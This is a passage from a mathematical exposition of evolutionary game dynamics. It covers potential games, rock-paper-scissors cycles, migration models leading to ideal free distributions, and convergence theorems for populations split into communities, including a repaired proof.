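With more strategies, a potential exists if additional players of i change the payoff to j exactly as additional players of j change the payoff to i. Congestion games meet this condition, as Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, explains: two routes affect each other only on the streets they share, where drivers on either route cause the same delay. Since only payoff differences matter for selection, Sandholm later weakened the condition. For a payoff matrix with three strategies, the weaker version amounts to

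a_12 + a_23 + a_31 = a_13 + a_32 + a_21.

The three-road game passes this test because all six entries are zero. Its potential, −y_0² − 2y_1² − 3y_2², has a single peak at the Nash equilibrium.

If W is symmetric, the population equation and the definition of the potential together give

Φ̇ = ½ Σ_i Σ_j M_ij (f_ji − f_ij)(r_i − r_j).

No term in this sum is negative, because people switch faster toward the strategy with the higher payoff. On a connected network, the potential keeps rising until all strategies in use have the same payoff. It cannot rise without limit, so the population state approaches the set of restricted Nash equilibria.

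By Theorem 2 of Como and colleagues, a population that starts with every strategy in use approaches a set that contains all the Nash equilibria and any restricted equilibrium that lacks a strategy also missing from some Nash equilibrium. This set can be too large to be informative. With constant payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, it includes the state where everyone plays the worst strategy, because that state and the Nash equilibrium both lack the middle strategy.

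A lemma in the same paper shows that near a restricted equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy absent from that equilibrium would earn more than those in use. If even a few people play it, its share rises, so the population cannot settle there. If the restricted equilibria are isolated points, the population must therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium. The proof leaves open only cases where restricted equilibria form a continuum along which the population might drift. If people also copy others who earn the same as they do, the communities' compositions converge to that of the whole population, a result that Govaert and colleagues extended to communities with migration.

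Even in a potential game with symmetric contact, communities can change which strategy wins. Suppose three technical standards each have a payoff equal to their share of users. Zino and colleagues find seven Nash equilibria in such games. Only three are stable, and in each of these everyone uses the same standard. In an undivided population, the standard that starts with the most users always wins, so one that starts with 40% takes over from rivals with 35% and 25%.

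Now suppose all users of the first standard are in one community and everyone else is in another. W is 1 within communities and 0.01 between them, and people copy only those who earn more. In the second community, users of the third standard switch to the second long before they hear much about the first. After about four units of time, the second standard has more users than the first. From then on it also has the highest payoff, and it eventually takes over both communities. Theorem 2 holds in both cases, but it does not determine which of the stable equilibria the population reaches.

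### Rock-paper-scissors

Without a potential, the population may never settle. Como and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors with the payoffs

r_0 = y_1 − y_2, r_1 = y_2 − y_0, r_2 = y_0 − y_1.

A win earns 1 and a loss costs 1, so the two sides of the test for a potential are 3 and −3.

In an undivided population, the replicator equation produces endless cycles around the Nash equilibrium of equal thirds. The average payoff is always zero and the three payoffs add up to zero, so the growth rates per head, ẏ_i / y_i, also add up to zero. The product y_0 y_1 y_2 therefore stays constant, and a population that starts away from the equilibrium can never reach it.

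Como and colleagues simulated the game with the same two communities and S-shaped rule as in the three-road example. The strategy shares kept oscillating in each community and in the whole population.

A simulation cannot prove that the cycles last forever, but the population equation explains why they do not quickly die out. Near the balanced equilibrium, the payoff differences are small and the meeting rates M_ij are close to their equilibrium value, which is the same for every pair of strategies. Small cycles therefore have nearly the same shape as in an undivided population and differ mainly in speed. With the simulated matrix, they run at 66% of the undivided speed, so one cycle takes about 33 units of time instead of 22. In this approximation the cycles neither grow nor shrink, so whether they do in the long run depends on the smaller terms it omits.

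## How movement between communities is modelled

When people move between communities, they change the communities' sizes and take their strategies with them. Govaert and colleagues describe the changing sizes with one equation and then combine it with copying. In both of their examples, people decide whether to move based on how crowded the communities are, so one can calculate the sizes before considering any game.

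### The flow equation

People in community h move to community k at the rate λ_hk φ_hk. The first factor, λ_hk, is a fixed tendency to make that particular move. The second, φ_hk, is a response that can change with the state of the population or with outside conditions such as the season. Neither is ever negative. The size of community h changes at the rate

η̇_h = Σ_k λ_kh φ_kh η_k − η_h Σ_k λ_hk φ_hk,

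which is inflow minus outflow. In λ_hk, people travel from h to k, whereas under W_hk strategies travel from k to h, because members of h observe members of k. The two matrices are independent: people may watch a community they cannot enter.

If all responses stay at 1, the sizes settle where the flows balance. For example, with λ_ab = 0.2 and λ_ba = 0.1, a third of the population ends up in a and two thirds in b, and any deviation from these sizes halves about every 2.3 units of time.

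The population is closed, so nobody is born, dies, or enters or leaves it. Anyone who leaves one community joins another, so the community sizes always add up to one.

### Moving to the best community

Under the first movement rule, everyone in community h receives a payoff π_h that depends only on the community's size and is separate from the game payoff r_i. People in community k move to the community with the highest π_h among those they can reach, which are those with λ_kh > 0. If n communities tie for the highest payoff, φ_kh is 1/n for each of them and zero for all others. Community k must itself count as reachable, because otherwise people would leave it even when it had the highest payoff.

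Govaert and colleagues take their payoff function from Cressman and Křivan (2006), in *Migration Dynamics for the Ideal Free Distribution*:

π_h = a_h (1 − η_h / κ_h).

An empty community offers a_h, and the payoff falls to zero when the community reaches its carrying capacity κ_h.

Suppose two communities have capacities of 0.6 and 0.2, that a_h = 1 in both, and that each starts with half the population. The first then has a payoff of 0.17 and the second −1.5. If every λ is 1, people leave the second community at rate 1, and after 0.69 units of time it has 0.25 of the population and the first has 0.75. Everyone's payoff is then −0.25, so nobody can gain by moving.

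Such a spread is an ideal free distribution. Fretwell and Lucas introduced the term in *On territorial behavior and other factors influencing habitat distribution in birds*. Their animals are ideal because they know the quality of every place, and free because they can settle anywhere without penalty. The theory also assumes that the animals compete equally well, that their number is fixed, and that crowding lowers the payoff in a place (Křivan, Cressman and Schneider, 2008, *The ideal free distribution*). The best place fills first. Once crowding has lowered its payoff to that of the empty second-best place, animals begin to settle there too. In the end, all occupied places have the same payoff and no empty place has a higher one. This distribution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the strategies are places.

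If every community is occupied, setting all payoffs equal to a common value v gives

η_h = κ_h (1 − v / a_h), where v = (Σ_h κ_h − 1) / Σ_h (κ_h / a_h).

With capacities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to one, v is zero and the sizes match the capacities for any values of a_h. With capacities of 0.6 and 0.2, the population exceeds the total capacity, so v is negative. The sizes are proportional to the capacities only because a_h is the same in both communities. If a_1 were 2 instead of 1, the sizes would be 0.72 and 0.28, and everyone would earn −0.4. A larger a_h makes an empty community more attractive, but it also makes the payoff fall faster with crowding, and the second effect is stronger in an overcrowded population.

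The ideal free distribution need not maximise the average payoff. In the example with a_1 = 2, the average is highest, at −0.37, when 66% of the population live in the first community. But people there would earn −0.2 while those in the second earned −0.7, so people would move to the first until the payoffs were equal again.

### Movement at equilibrium

The rule for ties needs a correction. If movers split equally between the two communities when payoffs are equal, the sizes drift from 0.75 and 0.25 toward one half each. The first community then immediately has the higher payoff, and people move back to it. Křivan and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing any split between tied communities. Payoffs stay equal only if the split is proportional to size, with three quarters of all choices going to the first community.

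People therefore keep moving at equilibrium. Members of the first community leave at a rate of 0.25 and members of the second at 0.75, so 0.1875 of the population moves in each direction per unit of time. Ecologists call this balanced dispersal. It keeps the communities' sizes constant but would still mix their strategies.

By contrast, movement stops if people never move to a lower payoff and their rate of moving varies continuously with the payoffs. For example, the rate could equal the payoff difference, which shrinks to zero as the payoffs become equal. Cressman and Křivan cite a review of five studies in which fish or birds reached the ideal free distribution. The animals stopped moving in only one of the studies, where the places were far apart.

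### Why the ideal free distribution is stable

Suppose that people never move to a lower payoff, and that some people from every other occupied community always move to a community with the highest payoff. The community with the highest payoff then gains members and loses none, so crowding lowers its payoff. (If several communities tie for the highest payoff, they gain members as a group.) The highest payoff therefore keeps falling until it reaches its minimum, v, which happens only at the ideal free distribution. Under any other distribution, at least one community has fewer members than at the ideal free distribution, so its payoff is above v. Cressman and Křivan used this argument to prove that community sizes converge to the ideal free distribution from any initial distribution.

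The argument depends on payoffs that decrease as a community grows. If payoffs increased with size instead, the best community would become better as people arrived, and a community with a small initial lead could draw in the whole population.

People can find a better community without knowing every community. They can visit one at random and stay only if it is better than the one they left. Manfred Milinski found that sticklebacks, which are small fish, behaved this way at feeding sites, and some continued to check other sites after the ideal free distribution had emerged.

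Random moves are a more serious complication, and their effect depends on how the other moves respond to payoffs. Suppose that in the example with capacities of 0.6 and 0.2, people sometimes choose a community at random and otherwise choose the best one. The sizes remain 0.75 and 0.25 as long as at most half of the choices are random, because the deliberate choices can offset the random ones. If people instead move to the better community at a rate equal to the payoff difference, random moves always change the sizes. A random rate of 0.1 in each direction changes them to about 0.725 and 0.275, which leaves the first community with too few members and a higher payoff than the second. Křivan and colleagues report that many experiments found too few animals in the better places, a pattern called undermatching.

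Stability is also less certain if a place's payoff depends on more than the number of its occupants. Cressman and Křivan mention two competing species whose Nash equilibrium is unstable when they compete strongly. Cantrell and Cosner say the theory is more complicated for predators and prey than for a single species. The same difficulty could arise if the payoff of living in a community depended on the strategies its members use.

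### When some moves are impossible

Govaert and colleagues do not establish how community sizes settle when people cannot move directly between all communities. Mandal and Tallapragada (2020) partly answer this in *Dynamics of a Stratified Population of Optimum Seeking Agents on a Network*. In their model, newcomers to a place earn less than earlier arrivals, but the equilibria are the same as if everyone there earned the newcomers' payoff.

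In one example, three places lie in a row. The payoff at each end is minus the share of the population living there, and the payoff in the middle is 5 lower than at an end with the same share. If people can move directly between the ends, the only equilibrium has half the population at each. If they must pass through the middle, any split between the ends is an equilibrium. A population that starts with 90% at one end and 10% at the other stays that way, although the payoffs are −0.9 and −0.1, because moving to the middle would lower a person's payoff to −5.

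Mandal and Tallapragada give a condition that rules out such traps. Any two communities must be connected by a route along which the payoffs of the communities when empty only rise, only fall, or rise and then fall. There is then a single equilibrium, in which all occupied communities have equal payoffs. In Cressman and Křivan's payoff function, the payoff of an empty community is a_h. If a_h is the same everywhere, the condition holds on every connected network where each move is possible in both directions. For example, communities with capacities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would still have sizes equal to their capacities at equilibrium, even if people could reach the third only through the second.

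This determines where the equilibrium is, but not whether every movement rule leads to it. Mandal and Tallapragada prove convergence for three rules whose rates vary continuously with the sizes. Their proof does not cover the rule of Govaert and colleagues, whose rates jump whenever a different community becomes the best. If the condition on routes fails, the final sizes can depend on the starting sizes and the movement rule.

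### Leaving a crowded community

Under the second movement rule of Govaert and colleagues, people leave a community because it is crowded, without comparing it with others. The response changes gradually:

φ̇_hk = (φ_hk − m)(1 − η_h / κ_h) φ_hk,

where m is its maximum. If φ_hk starts between zero and m, it rises toward m while community h is above its capacity and falls toward zero while h is below it. Since crowding affects all moves out of h in the same way, movers can easily end up somewhere even more crowded.

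With capacities of 0.6 and 0.2 and equal tendencies to move in both directions, the only stable rest point has sizes of 0.6 and 0.4, instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The first community is at its capacity and the second is at twice its capacity. Members of the second leave at the maximum rate, but members of the first keep replacing them at two thirds of that rate. With a_h = 1, the payoffs would be 0 in the first community and −1 in the second. Crowding alone can thus drive migration without producing an ideal free distribution. Govaert and colleagues also apply the rule to capacities that vary with the seasons, so the sizes never settle.

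### Births and deaths

A closed population cannot reduce its overcrowding, so everyone in the first example continues to earn −0.25. Cressman and Křivan also consider populations in which a place's payoff is its growth rate per head. In that case, deaths would exceed births until the population had shrunk to 0.8 of its original size, with 0.6 in the first community and 0.2 in the second. The communities would reach these sizes even if nobody moved, because each would grow or shrink to its own capacity. Movement that leads to the ideal free distribution does not change these sizes. For such populations, a closed model is a good approximation only when people move much faster than they reproduce and die.

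It also leaves out places where the population depends on immigrants to survive. Cantrell, Cosner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Natal Dispersal in Spatially Heterogenous Environments*, model species such as plants and reef fish, which disperse mainly when young. They prove that, at equilibrium, individuals either exactly replace themselves in every place, which is an ideal free distribution, or more than replace themselves in some places and fall short in others. In the second case, the productive places supply the rest with migrants.

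Cantrell and colleagues also show that a population whose dispersal leads to an ideal free distribution displaces an otherwise similar one whose dispersal does not. Selection can therefore act on the tendency to move, which Govaert and colleagues hold fixed.

### Copying and moving together

To add strategies, Govaert and colleagues assume that everyone in a community is equally likely to leave for a given destination. If 60% of a community's members play strategy 1, then so do 60% of those who leave. For copying they use the replicator equation of Como and colleagues, which gives

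ẋ_ih = Σ_k λ_kh φ_kh x_ik − x_ih Σ_k λ_hk φ_hk + η_h r_i Σ_k W_hk x_ik − x_ih Σ_j r_j Σ_k W_hk x_jk.

The first term represents the i-players who move into community h, and the second represents those who move out. The third and fourth are the gains and losses from copying, as in fixed communities. Summing the equation over strategies cancels the copying terms and leaves the flow equation. Summing it over communities cancels the migration terms, so migration can change a strategy's share of the whole population only indirectly, by changing who observes whom.

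The earlier example of two equal communities of commuters shows how the terms combine. There, 60% of a and 20% of b take the highway, and copying alone changes highway use by −0.104 in a and +0.155 in b. If members of b also move to a at a rate of 0.2, and nobody moves the other way, 0.02 highway users and 0.08 back-road drivers migrate per unit of time. The changes in highway use become −0.084 in a and +0.135 in b, which still sum to 0.051.

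Although migration adds highway users to a, it lowers the proportion of a's members who use the highway, because most of the newcomers take the back road. The proportion in b does not change through migration, since the people who leave are a representative sample. In general, migration changes a community's composition only through arrivals:

ż_ih = (1/η_h) Σ_k λ_kh φ_kh η_k (z_ik − z_ih) + (copying terms)/η_h.

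Migrants arriving in community h shift its composition toward that of the communities they came from. The shift is faster when h is small, because the same number of arrivals makes up a larger share of its population.

The response φ_hk may depend on the strategies that people play. For example, Govaert and colleagues suggest that a community's carrying capacity could depend on its composition. If hawks used up more of a territory's resources than doves, a change in strategies would change the rate at which animals leave. Under the two rules above, however, φ_hk depends only on sizes and capacities. Govaert and colleagues describe the movement mechanism in their abstract as "independent of the game-theoretic learning process". The sizes affect copying, because they help determine how often people observe members of each community, but are not affected by it.

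Even when φ_hk depends on composition, it is the same for every player in community h. The joint equation therefore does not cover migration in which players seek the community where their own strategy earns more, as they do in *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium*.

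## Selection under strategy-independent migration

Migration is strategy-independent when users of every strategy are equally likely to move, as when commuters change towns for reasons unrelated to whether they take the highway or back roads to work. Such migration affects a strategy's share of the whole population only by changing who observes whom. Two theorems by Govaert and colleagues limit this effect when payoffs are population-wide, meaning they depend only on the strategy mix of the whole population.

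### Where the population state can settle

Theorem 1 rests on four premises:

- Payoffs are population-wide and positive, and people copy by imitation of success with c = 0. They therefore switch at a rate equal to the payoff of the person they observe.
- The contact matrix W connects all communities, and members of each community meet one another. W need not be symmetric.
- Everyone in a community is equally likely to leave for a given destination, and nobody enters or leaves the population as a whole.
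- The population state y(t) converges to some state y*.

The theorem shows that y* is a restricted Nash equilibrium, so all strategies in use earn the same payoff. It also shows that every community whose size stays above some positive minimum ends up with the composition y*.

These premises hardly restrict migration. People may move because of crowding, the season or even the strategies that others play. Some communities may be unreachable from others, and community sizes may never stabilize.

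The premise that y(t) converges is harder to satisfy. Theorem 1 shows where the population state can settle but does not guarantee that it will, and in rock-paper-scissors the state may cycle indefinitely.

If the community sizes converge, the share of the population that lives in community h and plays strategy i converges to y_i* η_h*. Govaert and colleagues apply this to the hawk-dove game in three communities whose members move to the best one, so that the sizes approach an ideal free distribution. The communities have capacities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their sizes converge to these values. Since 20% of each community are hawks, hawks in the three communities make up 10%, 6% and 4% of the whole population.

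### A gap in the published proof

The published proof must show that people in the communities stop switching once the population state stops changing. It supposes that all payoffs are equal but strategy i is gaining players in some community h. Then the average share of i in the communities that h's members observe, weighted by how often they meet people there, must be greater than the share of i in h.

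Govaert and colleagues reject this inequality as impossible, but it often holds in a single community. For example, if 70% of one half of the population and 50% of the other half play A, members of the second half observe an average above 50%. The inequality cannot hold in every community at once, because the community with the largest share of i would then observe an average above the largest share. Como and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof for fixed communities, where the corresponding inequality would have to hold in every community.

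The proof also assumes that a constant population state means equal payoffs, but a strategy's gains in one community can offset its losses in another. In the earlier example of commuters in two communities, the highway has a payoff of 2.8 and the back road 2.5, yet the highway loses users in a and gains them in b. If W_ba were about 0.32 instead of 0.5, the gain and the loss would both be 0.104, and the population state would momentarily stop changing even though the payoffs differed.

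### A proof that follows the compositions

One can close both gaps by following each community's composition instead of the totals. Let α_hk = λ_kh φ_kh η_k / η_h be the rate at which people arrive in h from k, per member of h. Dividing the joint equation by the size of h and rearranging gives

ż_ih = Σ_k (r_i W_hk η_k + α_hk)(z_ik − z_ih) + z_ih Σ_k Σ_j W_hk η_k z_jk (r_i − r_j).

The first sum is a mixing term. It pulls the composition of h toward those of the communities its members observe or its newcomers come from. The second sum is a selection term, which is positive if i earns more than the people whom members of h observe.

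In the commuter example, mixing lowers the highway's share of community a at a rate of 0.28, while selection raises it at only 0.072. In community b, mixing raises the highway's share at 0.28 and selection adds 0.03. The better route can therefore lose users in one community, but not in the community where it has the smallest share, because mixing cannot lower its share there.

This holds in general. Suppose no community's composition is changing. Let i be the best-paid strategy in use, and let h be the community where its share is smallest. No term in the mixing sum is negative, because z_ik is at least z_ih for every k. No term in the selection sum is negative either, because nobody earns more than i-players. Since the composition of h is constant, every term must be zero.

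The mixing terms are zero only if every community that h observes has the same share of i as h. Those communities then also have the smallest share, and the same reasoning applies to the communities they observe. Because the network is connected, i has the same positive share everywhere. The selection terms are zero only if members of h observe nobody who earns less than i-players. As this is true in every community, all strategies in use earn the same.

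The argument does not require community sizes to be constant, so it also applies to communities that grow and shrink while their compositions stay the same.

A similar argument works if the population state converges but the compositions are still changing, provided that no community comes close to emptying and the rates of movement stay bounded. Payoffs eventually become nearly constant, and strategies that are dying out have too few players to affect the argument. Let i be the remaining strategy with the highest payoff. The smallest share of i in any community can fall only by amounts that shrink to zero. Over any sufficiently long period, this smallest share rises by at least some fixed amount, unless the communities have almost the same share of i and no remaining strategy has a lower payoff. It cannot keep rising by that amount, because a share cannot exceed one, so the remaining strategies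 must all have the same payoff at y*.

### How differences between communities disappear

Once all strategies in use earn the same payoff r, the selection term is zero and

ż_ih = Σ_k (r W_hk η_k + α_hk)(z_ik − z_ih).

Copying and migration now both move a community's composition toward those of other communities, so a strategy's largest share in any community cannot rise and its smallest cannot fall.

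The weights in this average change as people move, and the weight of k in h may differ from the weight of h in k. Moreau (2004), in *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms*, proved that such averaging still leads to a common value if the weights are bounded and, over every interval of some fixed length, the accumulated influence of at least one member of the network reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Copying on a connected network meets this condition, with or without migration, as long as no community comes close to emptying.

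With two communities, the difference between their compositions shrinks at the rate

r (W_ab η_b + W_ba η_a) + α_ab + α_ba.

The part that contains r comes from copying, and the arrival rates come from migration.

Migration can also change which strategy wins when one community cannot learn from the other. In an earlier example, members of community b copied people in a, but members of a observed only one another and all played a bad strategy. A good strategy survived among 53% of b and never reached a. The copying rates in that example, 2 toward the good strategy and 1 toward the bad one, are those of imitation of success with payoffs of 2 and 1. If people also move in both directions at constant rates, however low, newcomers from b bring the good strategy to a. The smaller of its shares in the two communities then keeps rising until everyone plays the good strategy.

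### Convergence with two strategies

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the population state does converge. It assumes, in addition to the earlier premises, that there are only two strategies, that W is symmetric, and that the payoffs come from a matrix with positive entries. Under these conditions, every evolutionarily stable state is asymptotically stable. If such a state ŷ contains both strategies, every population that starts with both strategies converges to it.

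The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction until the population comes to rest. Govaert and colleagues take the product

P(y) = y_1^ŷ_1 y_2^ŷ_2,

which has its only maximum at y = ŷ. Its logarithm is the function L(y) = Σ_i ŷ_i ln y_i that served the same purpose in a single population.

Migration cancels out of the population equation, which remains ẏ_1 = M_12 (r_1 − r_2), where M_12 is the rate at which players of the two strategies meet. Therefore

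L̇ = (ŷ_1 / y_1 − ŷ_2 / y_2) M_12 (r_1 − r_2)
= [M_12 / (y_1 y_2)] × [Σ_i ŷ_i r_i(y) − Σ_i y_i r_i(y)].

The last bracket is positive near ŷ by the definition of evolutionary stability. If both strategies are in use at ŷ, it is positive at every state other than ŷ. The factor in front of the bracket is 1 in an undivided population with W = 1. Communities and migration can make that factor larger or smaller, but not negative.

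The function L also measures how much the current mix differs from the stable one, because the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the two mixes, Σ_i ŷ_i ln(ŷ_i / y_i), equals a constant minus L. For the hawk-dove game, this divergence is 0.19 at 50% hawks, 0.04 at 10% and zero at 20%. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), Marc Harper proved for a single population that a state with every strategy in use is evolutionarily stable exactly when the divergence decreases over time from all nearby states. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015) traces the idea to earlier work by Ethan Akin and by Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund.

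The equation for ẏ_1 also determines the outcome of coordination games, where the mixed equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable. The strategy that earns more gains players in the population as a whole, whatever the pattern of migration, so under the premises of Theorem 2 migration cannot change which strategy wins.

Selection is faster when players of different strategies come into contact more often, so strategy-independent migration can change its speed a great deal. In the earlier example of two halves that play different strategies and hardly observe each other, M_12 is 0.0025. If people trade places until both halves have the same composition, M_12 rises to 0.126 and selection becomes about 50 times as fast. But if W were 2 between the halves, so that people mostly observed the other half, the same exchange would lower M_12 from 0.5 to 0.375 and slow selection.

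### Communities that empty

Both theorems need a further condition, because an empty community can cut the network in two. Suppose three communities, a, b and c, lie in a row, and members of a and c observe b but not each other. W is then connected, but if b is empty, nobody in a can learn from c.

Suppose all hawks live in a and all doves in c, with half the population in each. Hawks earn 4 and doves earn 5.5, but hawks and doves never meet. If nobody moves, the population stays at 50% hawks. This contradicts Theorem 1, which would require the state to be a restricted Nash equilibrium, and Theorem 2, which would require the population to converge to 20% hawks. The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that hawks and doves meet whenever W is connected, which is true only if enough communities are occupied.

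The problem can also arise when b empties gradually. In one example, each of two strategies earns a payoff equal to the share of the population that plays the other. Communities a and c each start with 40% of the population, and b with 20%. Everyone in a plays strategy 1, everyone in c plays strategy 2, and b is evenly split. W is 1 between neighbouring communities. Only members of b move, at a rate of 0.25 to each of a and c.

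By symmetry, the population stays at its equilibrium, where half play each strategy and both strategies earn 1/2. The compositions of a and c approach each other as people copy members of b and newcomers arrive from b, but b empties before they become equal. In the end, 83% of a and 17% of c play strategy 1. Under Theorem 1, both would be at 50%, since both remain occupied.

Averaging fails here because total contact over all time is finite. *Continuous-time consensus under persistent connectivity and slow divergence of reciprocal interaction weights* (Martin and Girard, 2011) gives a simple example of the same failure. Two agents interact for half of the first unit of time, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third, and so on. They interact in every unit of time, but their total contact time is 1, so about 14% of their original difference remains.

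The conclusions of Theorem 1 hold if the communities that keep a lasting share of the population remain connected to each other when the ones that empty are removed. According to Govaert and colleagues, a model can prevent permanently empty communities if people can reach every community, directly or through others, and some people move into any community that is empty. They consider this realistic for animals, which tend to reoccupy empty habitats. The rule of moving to the best community does not guarantee that empty communities refill, since nobody moves to a community that would be worse than the others even when empty.

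### More than two strategies

The global convergence that Hofbauer and Sigmund report for a single population holds for any number of strategies. Govaert and colleagues leave open whether it remains true for three or more strategies in communities with migration. The difficulty is that L now changes at the rate

L̇ = Σ_i Σ_j (ŷ_i / y_i) M_ij (r_i − r_j),

and each pair of strategies has its own meeting rate. With two strategies there is only one such rate, which one can take out of the sum. With three, frequent meetings between some pairs can give a large weight to negative terms.

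Close to the equilibrium this does not matter, as long as the communities stay connected and none nearly empties. All payoffs are then nearly equal, so the population state changes slowly while copying makes the communities' compositions alike. Every M_ij approaches the same multiple of y_i y_j, and the population follows the ordinary replicator equation at a different speed. The question therefore remains open only for populations that start farther away.

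Potential games have a different Lyapunov function, the potential itself. In fixed communities, the formula for its rise contains no negative terms, whatever the meeting rates are. Migration affects only those rates, so the potential still rises. Govaert and colleagues suggest using this fact, and also suggest considering strictly stable games, in which a strategy tends to lose its advantage as more people adopt it. They do not prove a result for these games, and a proof would have to deal with the unequal meeting rates.

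Migration can change the winner when there are three strategies, even if W is symmetric. In the earlier example of three technical standards, the standard with 40% of users lost to a rival with 35%, because the 40% lived in a separate community and the rival first absorbed the remaining 25%. Suppose people move between the two communities fast enough to mix them before the rival absorbs that 25%, and in numbers that keep the community sizes constant. Meeting rates then become proportional to y_i y_j, as in an undivided population, and the standard that starts with 40% wins.

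### Seasonal migration

Govaert and colleagues simulated the hawk-dove game in two communities whose carrying capacities vary with the seasons:

κ_1 = 0.5 + 0.25 sin t, κ_2 = 0.5 − 0.25 sin t.

When one place can support three quarters of the population, the other can support only one quarter. Animals leave a community faster as it becomes overcrowded, following the gradual response from the previous section. Their tendency to move is 0.5 from the first community to the second and 0.8 in the other direction. Both responses start at 0.05, but the paper gives no value for their maximum, m. The contact matrix has W_11 = 0.7 and all other entries equal to 0.3.

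From about t = 22, the community sizes oscillate periodically and never settle, while the mix of strategies approaches 20% hawks and 80% doves in each community and in the population as a whole. The number of hawks in a community therefore rises and falls every year, even after the mix of strategies there has stopped changing.

The seasons still affect the speed of selection. Once the communities have the same composition, the population follows the ordinary replicator equation multiplied by

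Σ_h Σ_k η_h W_hk η_k = 0.3 + 0.4 η_1².

If 70% of the population live in the first community, where members meet one another most often, a small deviation from 20% hawks halves in about 1.7 units of time. If only 30% live there, it takes about 2.6.

Differences between the communities disappear faster than that. Near the equilibrium, where everyone earns 5.8, copying alone reduces them at a rate of 5.8 × 0.3 = 1.74, so they halve about every 0.4 units of time. Migration makes them shrink even faster. The simulation fits both theorems, but it is not a strong test of Theorem 1's claim that migration can be almost arbitrary, because copying would have made the communities alike without migration.

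### When the speed of migration decides the winner

When there are two strategies and W is not symmetric, the outcome can depend on how fast people move. Suppose two people each earn 2 if they use the same convention and 1 otherwise. If a share y_A of the population uses A, users of A earn 1 + y_A on average and users of B earn 2 − y_A. In an undivided population, the convention with more than half of the users wins.

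Community a has 48% of the population, and everyone there uses A. Community b has 52%, and everyone there uses B. Let W_aa = W_bb = W_ab = 1 and W_ba = 2, so a given member of b observes a given member of a twice as often as the reverse.

At the start, A earns 1.48 and B earns 1.52. Without migration, copying between the communities changes the number of A-users as follows:

ẋ_Aa = −0.48 × 1 × 0.52 × 1.52 = −0.379,
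ẋ_Ab = 0.52 × 2 × 0.48 × 1.48 = +0.739.

A's share of the population rises at a rate of about 0.36, although A earns less. It passes 50% after less than 0.1 units of time. From then on A also earns more, and it takes over both communities.

The initial rise comes from mixing. Near the threshold both conventions earn about 1.5, so people copy either one at nearly the same rate when they observe it. Copying draws both communities toward a weighted average in which a counts for 65% and b for 35%, because members of b give so much attention to a. This mixing would bring A to 65%.

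Now let people also move, in equal numbers in both directions so that the sizes stay constant. Migration draws both communities toward an average weighted by their sizes, in which A has 48%. The result depends on which process does most of the mixing. Let G be the difference between A's share of a and its share of b, which starts at 1. If both payoffs are held at 1.5, then

ẏ_A = 0.374 G, Ġ = −(2.22 + λ_ab + λ_ba) G,

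with every response φ set to 1. By the time the communities are alike, A's share has risen by 0.374 / (2.22 + λ_ab + λ_ba).

| Rate at which members of a leave | Rate at which members of b leave | A's share after mixing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65% | A |
| 1 | 0.92 | 57% | A |
| 10 | 9.2 | 49.7% | B |

At the highest of these rates, the communities become alike before A reaches half of the population. B then earns slightly more than A everywhere, and selection slowly eliminates A. The winning strategy changes when members of community a leave at a rate of a little over 8, allowing for the small effect of selection during the mixing.

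To migrate that fast, people would have to change communities several times for every time they copied someone. In this example, they copy at a rate of about 1.5 in community a and 2.2 in community b, counting the times they copy someone who uses the same convention. The threshold is so high because A starts only two percentage points below half, and a small gain carries it past half. If A started with a smaller share, slower migration could prevent it from winning.

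The example also depends on people copying others who earn no more than they do. Under pairwise proportional imitation, members of community a would switch to B because it earns more, and nobody in community b would switch to A, so B would win with or without migration.

### When copying does not mix the communities

Under pairwise proportional imitation, fixed communities can stay different forever once all strategies in use earn the same. Migration supplies the mixing that copying does not, because people take their strategies with them whether or not those strategies are better. The compositions change at the rate

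ż_ih = Σ_k α_hk (z_ik − z_ih).

Whether they become alike now depends on who moves where, and for how long.

In the two-route example, 68% of community a and 32% of community b end up on the highway under this copying rule. Each community has half the population, and the two routes are equally fast. If people then begin to move between the communities, which have carrying capacities of 0.6 and 0.2, with a_h = 1 in both, the community sizes move toward the ideal free distribution of 0.75 and 0.25.

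If movers always choose the best community, and split in proportion to community size once the communities are equally good, people keep moving at equilibrium. The difference between the communities then halves about every 0.69 units of time, and eventually half of each community takes the highway.

The result is different if people move only to a better community, at a rate equal to the payoff difference. A quarter of the population then moves from b to a, and nobody moves the other way. The newcomers lower the highway's share of a to 56%, while its share of b stays at 32%. As the communities' payoffs become equal, movement fades so quickly that its total is finite, like the contact between the two agents in Martin and Girard's example. The communities reach the same sizes under both rules, but their compositions become the same only if people keep moving.

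## Local payoffs, and how much migration local differences survive

Govaert and colleagues prove that communities become alike, but only when payoffs are population-wide. When payoffs are local and depend on whom one meets, as with a village greeting, selection can drive two communities toward different strategies while migration mixes them. The outcome depends on whether selection or migration is stronger.

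### Two coupled replicator equations

Let communities a and b each contain half the population. A share q of everyone's encounters is with members of their own community, and the remaining 1 − q is with members of the other. Strategy i then earns

r_ia = Σ_j a_ij [q z_ja + (1 − q) z_jb]

in a, and the same expression with a and b exchanged gives its payoff in b. People copy only within their own community, and time runs at a pace that makes W_hh η_h equal to 1. They also move between the communities in equal numbers, whatever their strategy, so that newcomers replace a fraction m of each community per unit of time. The compositions follow

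ż_ia = z_ia (r_ia − r̄_a) + m (z_ib − z_ia),
ż_ib = z_ib (r_ib − r̄_b) + m (z_ia − z_ib),

where r̄_h is the average payoff in community h. Imitation of success and pairwise proportional imitation both lead to these equations, because they differ only when people copy across community lines.

Geneticists have long used equations of this form for gene variants in separate habitats. Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, gives the version with q = 1, where fitness depends only on the local mix. With two variants and two habitats, every population converges to a rest point, because a larger share of a variant in one habitat can only help that variant in the other, through migrants. The same holds in a coordination game with q below 1, where encounters across the border help too. We therefore only need to find the rest points and check their stability.

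### Two conventions side by side

Suppose two people each earn v if they use the same convention and nothing if they do not. Let z_a and z_b be the shares of the two communities that use convention A. In community a, users of A earn v [q z_a + (1 − q) z_b] and users of B earn v minus that amount, so

ż_a = v z_a (1 − z_a) [2q z_a + 2(1 − q) z_b − 1] + m (z_b − z_a).

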